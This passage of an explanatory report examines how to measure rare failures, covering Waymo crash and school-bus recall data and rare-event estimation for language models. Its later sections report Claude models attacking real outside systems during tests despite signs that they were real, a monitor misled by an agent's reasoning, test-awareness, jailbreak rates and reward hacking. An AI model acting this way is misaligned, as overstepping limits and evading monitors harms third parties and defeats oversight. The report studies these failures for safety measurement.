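The results for physical control are encouraging, but they mostly measure average performance. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) tested models that control a simulated nuclear reactor. A model trained on 1,000 scenarios came within 5% of the target power in 37% of 2,000 runs, while one trained on 100,000 scenarios came within 1% in 92% of runs. This is a large improvement in ordinary test runs, but even 2,000 runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 0.15% at 95% confidence.

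In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo trained models on 447,000 hours of human driving. As computing power increased, prediction error fell steadily and performance in simulated driving improved. These models learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, and the trends again describe averages. The self-play driving agents tested by Cornelisse and colleagues gained much less from extra maps after the first thousand.

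Tests of software agents under deliberate disturbance give mixed results. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) compared agents with 8 to 32 billion parameters that complete tasks by calling other programs. Larger agents did better under normal conditions, but most lost at least as much performance as smaller ones when the researchers disturbed the effects of their actions. For one family, the drop grew from 29.3% at the smallest size to 37.7% at the largest. In *CAVEAT* (2026), by contrast, newer and larger models were better at resisting a shopping site designed to steer them towards worse purchases. With little reasoning, the three sizes of GPT-5.6 made the best purchase 0%, 11.7% and 51.7% of the time, and with more reasoning the largest reached 90%. All three sizes of the older GPT-5 scored zero, so size alone did not help those models.

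*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares the computing power needed for attack and defence. Without safety training, larger language models were not consistently more robust. When attackers and defenders both doubled their computing power, attackers gained more than defenders at every model size tested. The gap narrowed as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage.

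### A test that could settle the question

To make a similar comparison for a physical system, researchers would train a series of driving policies, each with ten times as much experience as the last. For each policy, they would measure average performance and use rare-event simulation to estimate the natural rate of serious failures. They would also train a new attacker from scratch and record how much computing it needed to cause failures in, say, half of all encounters, counting only failures that a competent driver would have avoided. Reusing an old attacker would make the later policies look safer than they are, as it did in Go.

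More training could be enough for machines that nobody has reason to attack, if the simulator were accurate and the natural failure rate kept falling to the level that cars require. For other machines, the compute needed for a successful attack would also have to grow faster than the compute used in training. If an attacker could always succeed with a tenth or a quarter of the training compute, as in Go, more training would stop only attackers who could not get that much compute.

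## Do safety figures hold in real use? The record of driverless taxis

A failure rate applies to one version of a system under one set of operating conditions, and driverless-taxi companies keep changing both by updating the software, introducing new vehicles and expanding to new cities. If measured safety holds through these changes, regulators can rely on a long record when they consider the next version. Otherwise, much of that record describes software no longer in use. The best evidence comes from Waymo, because it publishes its driverless mileage and other operators publish little or none.

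Waymo's cars combine learned and engineered parts. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features Waymo designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, and the cars can contact a human agent for information in unusual situations. The Waymo research models that Baniodeh and colleagues studied learned by imitating people. Because Waymo's safety data page does not state how much of the driving, if any, comes from reinforcement learning, the record can't show how safe reinforcement learning is. It can still show whether safety figures for a complicated, partly learned driving system stay valid as the system and its surroundings change.

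### 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes.

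| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These figures include every crash, whoever was at fault. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain. The 95% figure is the least certain of the three because it is based on three crashes, which is consistent with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%.

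### The insurance institute's study

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found a large safety advantage for Waymo, though from fewer driverless miles. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

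The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. For most of that period, companies had to report almost any physical contact, while human drivers fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported, which left 64 of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars.

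This judgement is subjective, but the result would reverse only if the researchers were badly wrong. Waymo would match the human rate at about 203 reportable crashes, which would mean the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the other 308, or 45%.

The table shows crashes per million miles by city. The first two columns of figures come from the IIHS study and count crashes of all severities. The other three count only injury crashes, and the last uses data up to June 2026.

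| Area | All crashes, Waymo | All crashes, human | Human injury rate, IIHS | Human injury rate, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 1.33 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 1.27 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 1.73 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.42 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 1.28 | 4.06 | 1.49 | 3.77 | 0.67 |

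In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes in about 560,000 miles, when Waymo had just started there. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so we can infer almost nothing from it about whether the cars were worse in a new city. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

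### Which human drivers?

Waymo's benchmark for human injury crashes is two and a half times the rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated. One reason is that Waymo assumes 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so it multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, this adjustment accounts for almost the whole difference.

In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than five times the IIHS figure. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while IIHS used an average for the whole urbanised area. Dense districts tend to have more crashes. Waymo's approach is sensible in principle, because a taxi in the city centre should be compared with other traffic there, but the result then depends heavily on how well the weighting works.

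Waymo therefore has the lower injury-crash rate whichever benchmark is used, though the size of its advantage varies. Its rate of 0.67 is still 55% below the lower IIHS rate of 1.49. That comparison disadvantages Waymo because its figure includes any alleged injury, while the human figure includes only injuries in police records. When Teoh and colleagues applied their own standard to Waymo's crashes, they found 81% fewer injury crashes.

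Injuries fell partly because some of the cars were empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the Waymo vehicle. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags deployed have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

Another objection, made by Streetsblog USA (2026), is that the average human driver is far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues note that the human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Beating that rate shows that replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars would prevent crashes, but not that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person could. Waymo tests collision avoidance against such a driver, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for one because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

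The insurers' association NAMIC is still asking for credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026). Waymo points to a study of 25 million miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. The study is not fully independent, because the reinsurer Swiss Re carried it out with Waymo.

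### Passing 275 million miles

At more than four million miles a week, Waymo would have reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in early July 2026. Passing their test also requires driving that far without a single death.

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and does not report fatal crashes separately. It says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

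The distance also depends on the benchmark, so 275 million miles has no special significance for taxis on city streets. Kalra and Paddock based that figure on the national death rate on all roads. On the streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. With that rate as the benchmark, the same formula requires about 136 million miles without involvement in a fatal crash.

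Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the car stays the same, whereas Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a December 2025 recall covered releases from 20 August until just before the 5 November release. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that Waymo drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 11 weeks spanned by the recalled releases would supply roughly 22 million miles, or 8% of the distance the test requires. Even four million miles a week would supply only 16%.

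Developers do not have to gather safety evidence for a new version from scratch if they have good reason to think it is at least as safe as the last. In Zhao and colleagues' example, 11 weeks of Waymo's driving would be enough if developers were 99% sure of this, but not if they were only 80% sure.

### Has the average changed?

Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes at 170 million miles and the same reduction at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). But this figure is cumulative, so it changes slowly. Miles driven between March and June 2026 make up about 19% of the latest total. If the injury-crash rate had doubled in those months, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

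Subtracting the March totals from the June totals gives a more sensitive check of recent performance. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* that Waymo had 707 fewer injury crashes than expected by March. Together with the 82% reduction, this implies between 150 and 161 injury crashes by March, compared with about 183 by June. Waymo therefore had between 22 and 33 injury crashes in the latest 51 million miles, whereas its earlier rate would have produced about 36. Changes in method between the two updates could affect this estimate, but it shows no sign that Waymo's cars were getting worse.

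Older data show a similar pattern. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while its driverless mileage grew about fourfold. The fall could be due to chance, but a sharp rise would probably have been visible. Waymo added Atlanta to its safety data in 2026, and its cars there have had 87% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

So far, the average injury rate has held up as Waymo has changed its software and entered new cities. The comparison covers only surface streets in places with little snow, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to analyse. Waymo is also still changing its operating domain and vehicles. In October 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would soon carry passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas.

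Average safety figures can hold steady even when the cars have serious faults in unusual situations, such as on flooded roads, which a simulator might leave out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that could make Waymo's cars slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road, even if the water might be too deep to cross.

### The school buses

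American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far Waymo's cars were driving.

The Austin school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. In one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the car drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school, and Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it would.

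A fault in Waymo's software meant that a car that had stopped for a school bus, or was about to, could drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its arm. Waymo finished updating the software in all affected cars on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. On 10 December, Waymo filed a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

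The first release covered by the recall dates from 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July. If the August release introduced the fault, those miles could not have revealed it, because they were driven on earlier software.

Incidents continued after the update. School Bus Fleet quotes a letter in which the Austin district counted five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had written to reassure it. Some of these may have happened before the update reached every car. Incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 are clearer evidence, because they happened about two months after Waymo completed the update. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining them.

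On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to the agency's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation took place after 17 November 2025. The query replaces that investigation and will also look for the cause of the later incidents. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but police officers do not see every violation.

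The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because Waymo drove much further after the update than before. Its cars covered roughly 25 million miles from 20 August to 17 November, at two million a week, and roughly 200 million over the following year, at about four million a week. With an unchanged rate per mile, almost 90% of the incidents would have come after the update. If the true share was, say, 60%, the rate fell by about 80%. The fall would be somewhat smaller after allowing for the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Outsiders cannot calculate it properly because the total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

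Crash statistics would not have revealed the fault, because when a car illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone, those miles still count as crash-free. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

### When the records leave something out

Even when a failure is recorded, the record may lack important details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate how much difference this can make. Their example is a monitor that allows or overrides each manoeuvre a car plans. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly, and a log may record the failure but not which kind it was.

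Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, the method that Zhao and colleagues applied to road tests. Before the monitor goes into use, an assessor is 90% confident that it fails at most 1.09 times in ten billion decisions. After a long run without failures, the assessor becomes 95% confident that the monitor meets some weaker limit. The monitor then fails once, and the assessor's confidence drops. Salako and Muhammad ask how many more correct decisions the monitor must make to bring that confidence back to 95%.

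If the first failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, about ten billion more are enough, as long as the log does not record the type of failure. If the type is recorded, the number rises to about ten trillion, provided the assessor can rule out a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ for either type. Without that assumption, no number of correct decisions is enough.

The last result follows because the assessor is confident that the monitor rarely fails but hasn't specified how its failures divide between the two types. A sceptic could therefore believe that a good monitor sometimes intervenes needlessly but never misses a danger. A single missed danger would then prove that this monitor is not a good one, and confidence would fall to zero. The sceptic can't draw that conclusion if the log records only that the monitor failed once, without giving the type of failure.

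A log that omits failure types can therefore support a more confident claim than one that records them, even though both calculations use the least favourable assumptions. This problem arises only after a failure, because a log without failures has no types to omit. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that the log allows and using the lowest confidence. They studied missing labels and left incorrect ones to later work. They also warn that their results apply only to periods without significant changes to the software or its surroundings.

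Missing details could also affect Waymo's figures. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. The total includes only three serious crashes, so three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. IIHS had similar problems. It had to reduce 1,692 reports from all companies to 977 separate incidents, and companies had removed parts of nearly all the descriptions, sometimes the entire text. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

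### Data that would settle the question

Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every operator to report its mileage by month and location, and to state whether a person was supervising. They also want a standard injury scale and a record of whether the software or a person was driving just before impact. To check whether safety figures still hold after software changes, regulators would also need the software version for every crash and every mile. Developers could then publish the crash rate they expect from each release before it goes on the road, and anyone could compare it with the actual rate.

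To tell a doubled crash rate from an unchanged one with reasonable reliability, analysts need enough driving to expect about 13 crashes at the old rate. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, this would take about 20 million miles, or five weeks at four million miles a week. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, it would take about 1.2 billion miles, or nearly six years. Waymo will have replaced its software many times by then, so even perfect records would not be enough to judge a single version on these crashes.

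Safety around a known hazard should be measured per encounter, not per mile. In the school-bus case, NHTSA would need to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus and how many times they passed it illegally, for each software release before and after 17 November 2025. Cameras on the buses could supply the same two counts for human drivers, which would test Waymo's belief that its updated cars do better than people.

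## Can the residual risk of language-model agents be measured?

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents, which write code, browse websites and operate other software. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can quantify these agents' rare failures. Waymo can count its crashes because people broadly agree on what a crash is and its cars drive only in certain places, but neither condition holds for language-model agents.

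### How reinforcement learning trains a language-model agent

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program draws one. The model first learns these probabilities by predicting text that people have written.

Reinforcement learning then treats the model as a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one attempt at a task. An agent can also write commands for other programs, and their output is added to the text. At the end of an episode, a grader assigns a reward, for example if the agent's code passes a set of tests. As with a driving agent, the algorithm adjusts the weights according to the reward, and much of the training takes place in simulations, such as mock websites.

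### What a car has and an agent lacks

A taxi company can limit its cars to certain streets and weather, but the users of a general-purpose agent can ask for anything, in any wording, and connect it to software its developers have never seen. So nobody can list the situations the agent will meet, let alone say how often each will occur.

Engineers can also use physics to calculate how close a car is to a crash, and splitting and barrier certificates both depend on such a measure. No equivalent measure exists for how close an agent is to deleting the wrong database, and a harmless command may differ from a disastrous one by a single character.

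Researchers also have no agreed definition of failure. They usually have a second language model judge the outputs, but the text being judged can mislead it. Anthropic's September 2026 alignment assessment describes a monitor that flagged only about 1% of an agent's actions in a serious incident, because the agent's written reasoning had persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

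Language models do have some advantages for measurement, and the optimistic case depends on them. A tester can run the actual model instead of a simulated copy, restart it from any point, and read the exact probability of every token.

### Changing the weights to make a rare output common

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply importance sampling to language models. They fix a prompt, define a rare event in the model's output, and train a copy of the model until the event becomes common. The training objective rewards the copy for making the event more likely and penalises it at every token for departing from the original model's probabilities. Without the penalty, the copy might learn one easy way to produce the event and neglect the others. The algorithm strengthens the penalty whenever the importance weights become too uneven.

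After 300 rounds, the researchers freeze the copy, draw fresh outputs from it and use the importance weights to correct for the change.

Most of their test events were harmless, such as a particular token appearing within the next 10 to 50 tokens. Researchers can check the answer for these events because the original model assigns the token a probability at every step, even when it does not appear. Averaging these probabilities over ordinary runs gives a precise reference value. After the words "Once upon a time", for example, the small model GPT-2 includes "Sorceress" in its next 50 tokens about six times in 100,000.

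The researchers tested 319 events, the rarest with a probability of about 10⁻⁹, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For 60 events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ on the smaller model, they used only 128 outputs per estimate. On average, 95% of estimates fell within about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 15) of the true probability, which is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in 100,000.

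For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 outputs to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 92 million for naive sampling. Including the training of the copy, it used about 950 times less compute. It helped less with more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in any order, it used at best 11 times less compute, and for the more common combinations it used more than naive sampling.

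A dangerous act by an agent is more like the complicated events. It may also come at the end of a very long run, and the importance weight includes a factor for every token. The method worked well as outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens, but each run in the incidents that Anthropic investigated lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that even weights do not rule out routes to the event that the copy never produced. Importance sampling has the same limitation in driving simulations.

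### Assuming a share of hostile users

A fixed prompt leaves out users, some of whom will try to make a model break its safety rules. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such attempts, known as *jailbreaks*, succeed across a population of users.

Their method is a form of splitting, so it needs a measure of how close a conversation is to failure. They derive one from Llama Guard, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. They condense its internal activations into a short list of numbers and find the direction along which these vary most. A conversation's position along that direction is its danger level. Finally, they use labelled examples to correct for false alarms and misses.

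In the experiment, one language model attacked another by rewording harmful requests over as many as 20 turns. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, depending on the turn. The researchers multiplied this success rate by η, the assumed share of hostile users. If η is one in 1,000, the overall rate is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

For values of η from 0.1% to 10%, the estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the true error could be much larger than 2.6%.

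More importantly, jailbreaks in this experiment became rare only when the researchers multiplied their rate by η, the share of hostile users, which they assumed and did not measure. If the real share is ten times higher, so is the risk. The researchers also assumed that ordinary users add almost no risk. If one ordinary conversation in 10,000 ended in a violation, ordinary users would add about as much risk as the attackers.

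The method's mathematical guarantee limits only how far the estimate can be above the true value. The estimate could still be far too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. The method can also be inaccurate on new kinds of attack. On a second kind, the error was about 42% until the researchers recalibrated the method with labelled examples of that attack, which reduced the error to 2.9%. They couldn't do this for an attack that hasn't been invented yet, because there would be no examples to label.

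### Forecasting from a small test

A developer might test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask what the developer can learn from the small test about failures that did not occur in it.

A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt, because the model draws its tokens at random. The researchers therefore measure each query's probability of producing the harmful output, however small, and how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. According to extreme value theory, the logarithm of this highest probability should often shrink towards zero as a power of the number of queries. The researchers fit this curve to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

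Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 produces a harmful output with probability 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴. A test of 1,000 queries would probably show no failures, but the exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If this pattern continues, the probability will be 10⁻² for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and one in ten for the most dangerous in 100,000.

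The researchers tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

These results show that a small test provides more information than its count of failures. But the forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, and hostile users change their approach when one fails. The experiments also extended the curve by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would require a factor of a million. In most of the experiments, a "harmful output" was one specific sentence or keyword, because its probability is easy to calculate.

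### Correct once and correct every time

Results on much simpler tasks raise doubts about these methods. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but their average chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, was 86%.

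Some of this drop is expected from repetition alone. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A single trial exposes the first kind of failure if someone thinks to ask the question, but exposing the second takes many repetitions.

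Models from different companies also tended to make the same errors. In one set of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. Success in one scenario may therefore be weak evidence of success in a similar one, and a second model used as a check may have the same gap as the first.

The test is a poor measure of how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly. The questions also involved no tools or long tasks, although Kelly and colleagues cite research in which agents' consistency improved more slowly than their accuracy.

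### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its Claude models had entered real outside computer systems during tests. The company later found a fourth incident. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing their surroundings as simulated. In September it revised this view, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that real systems were involved and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed the most serious run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

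It is very hard to say how rare this behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing similar or worse beyond the four incidents, which comprised seven runs. That is about one run in 70 million, but few of those transcripts could have contained such an incident. When Anthropic simulated the situation, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that it designed this test to provoke such actions and does not know how often similar conditions arise in use. The search and the simulation could each give correct rates for the situations they covered, but none of these rates is the residual risk.

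A language model may also act differently because it has worked out that it is in a test, a problem that car testers do not usually have. In the simulated version, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were not real. The test therefore can't show what they would do on the real internet if they were less ready to conclude that it was not real.

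### A gap in training, a wrong goal or a faulty test?

The test set-up was clearly at fault, because it connected the models to the internet, gave them false information and did not say which systems were off limits. But these faults do not explain why clearer evidence made so little difference. One model recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the exercise included it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

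Incomplete learning, in the loose sense of a lasting gap, explains more. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that concludes "this is a simulation" during training is usually right. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. The idea that training left something out is supported by an experiment in which researchers gave a half-trained version of the model from the most serious incident a wider range of exercises in appropriate conduct. Anthropic's exercises of this kind include impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the experimental model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning and the released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic had left some early exercises of this kind out of the released model's training, and now considers that a mistake.

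Even so, the model had some ability to read the evidence. When researchers showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This fits goal misgeneralisation. "Complete the task" and "complete the task within the permitted limits" earn the same reward as long as the limits never get in the way, much as "go right" and "reach the coin" did in CoinRun.

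The comparison with CoinRun holds only if the reward was correct, but some of Anthropic's training environments were flawed. Where they rewarded shortcuts, the resulting behavior is better described as reward hacking. A model that Anthropic deliberately trained to exploit such flaws attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary models it tested did so. However, Anthropic found no single cause, and milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, although they probably would have if the rewards had been steadily reinforcing them.

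The most plausible account combines these explanations: a faulty test created an unusual situation, and training had not settled whether the task or its limits should come first. For measurement, the label matters less than the gap in Anthropic's earlier tests, which had never combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. A failure rate calculated from those tests would have left out this behaviour, however many times Anthropic ran them.

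### Forecasts scored against real use

Developers could fairly test the optimistic view by publishing the failure rates they expect before they release a model, then comparing them with the rates observed afterwards. OpenAI has come closest to doing this. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a new model before its release, so that researchers can count how often the model's replies show each kind of misbehaviour.

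The Decoder reports that OpenAI tested this on four models, using about 1.3 million conversations. For one of them, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they could see any data from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts. The replayed conversations also looked much more like real use to the models than traditional tests did, which reduces the problem of models recognising a test.

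This is good evidence that realistic conversations predict common misbehaviour better than difficult prompts do. But judging forecasts only by direction is lenient, because a forecast that a rate will double counts as correct if the rate rises tenfold. Past conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked, and they are unlikely to reveal very rare behaviour. A sample of 200,000 conversations has an 82% chance of containing no example of something that happens once in a million conversations.

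Outsiders would also need a way to check the forecasts. To test whether public data can replace its private records, OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with five of its models. It cautions that older public conversations may not produce the same failures or failure rates as current private ones.

After release, evidence should accumulate much faster than it does for cars. If users send a billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion queries will happen about once a day, and a few weeks of cases would be enough to check a forecast to within a factor of two. A similar check on Waymo's serious crashes would take years. But the real failures would be hard to find, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise about 100,000 false alarms for each real failure.

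A convincing test would require developers to publish numerical forecasts for severe failures, including failures by agents that use tools, and let an outside group choose the judge and score the results. If most forecasts came within a factor of ten, even for models with new abilities, regulators could reasonably begin to rely on them. If the forecasts missed mainly in situations absent from past conversations, they would be useful only for failures that developers already knew to look for.
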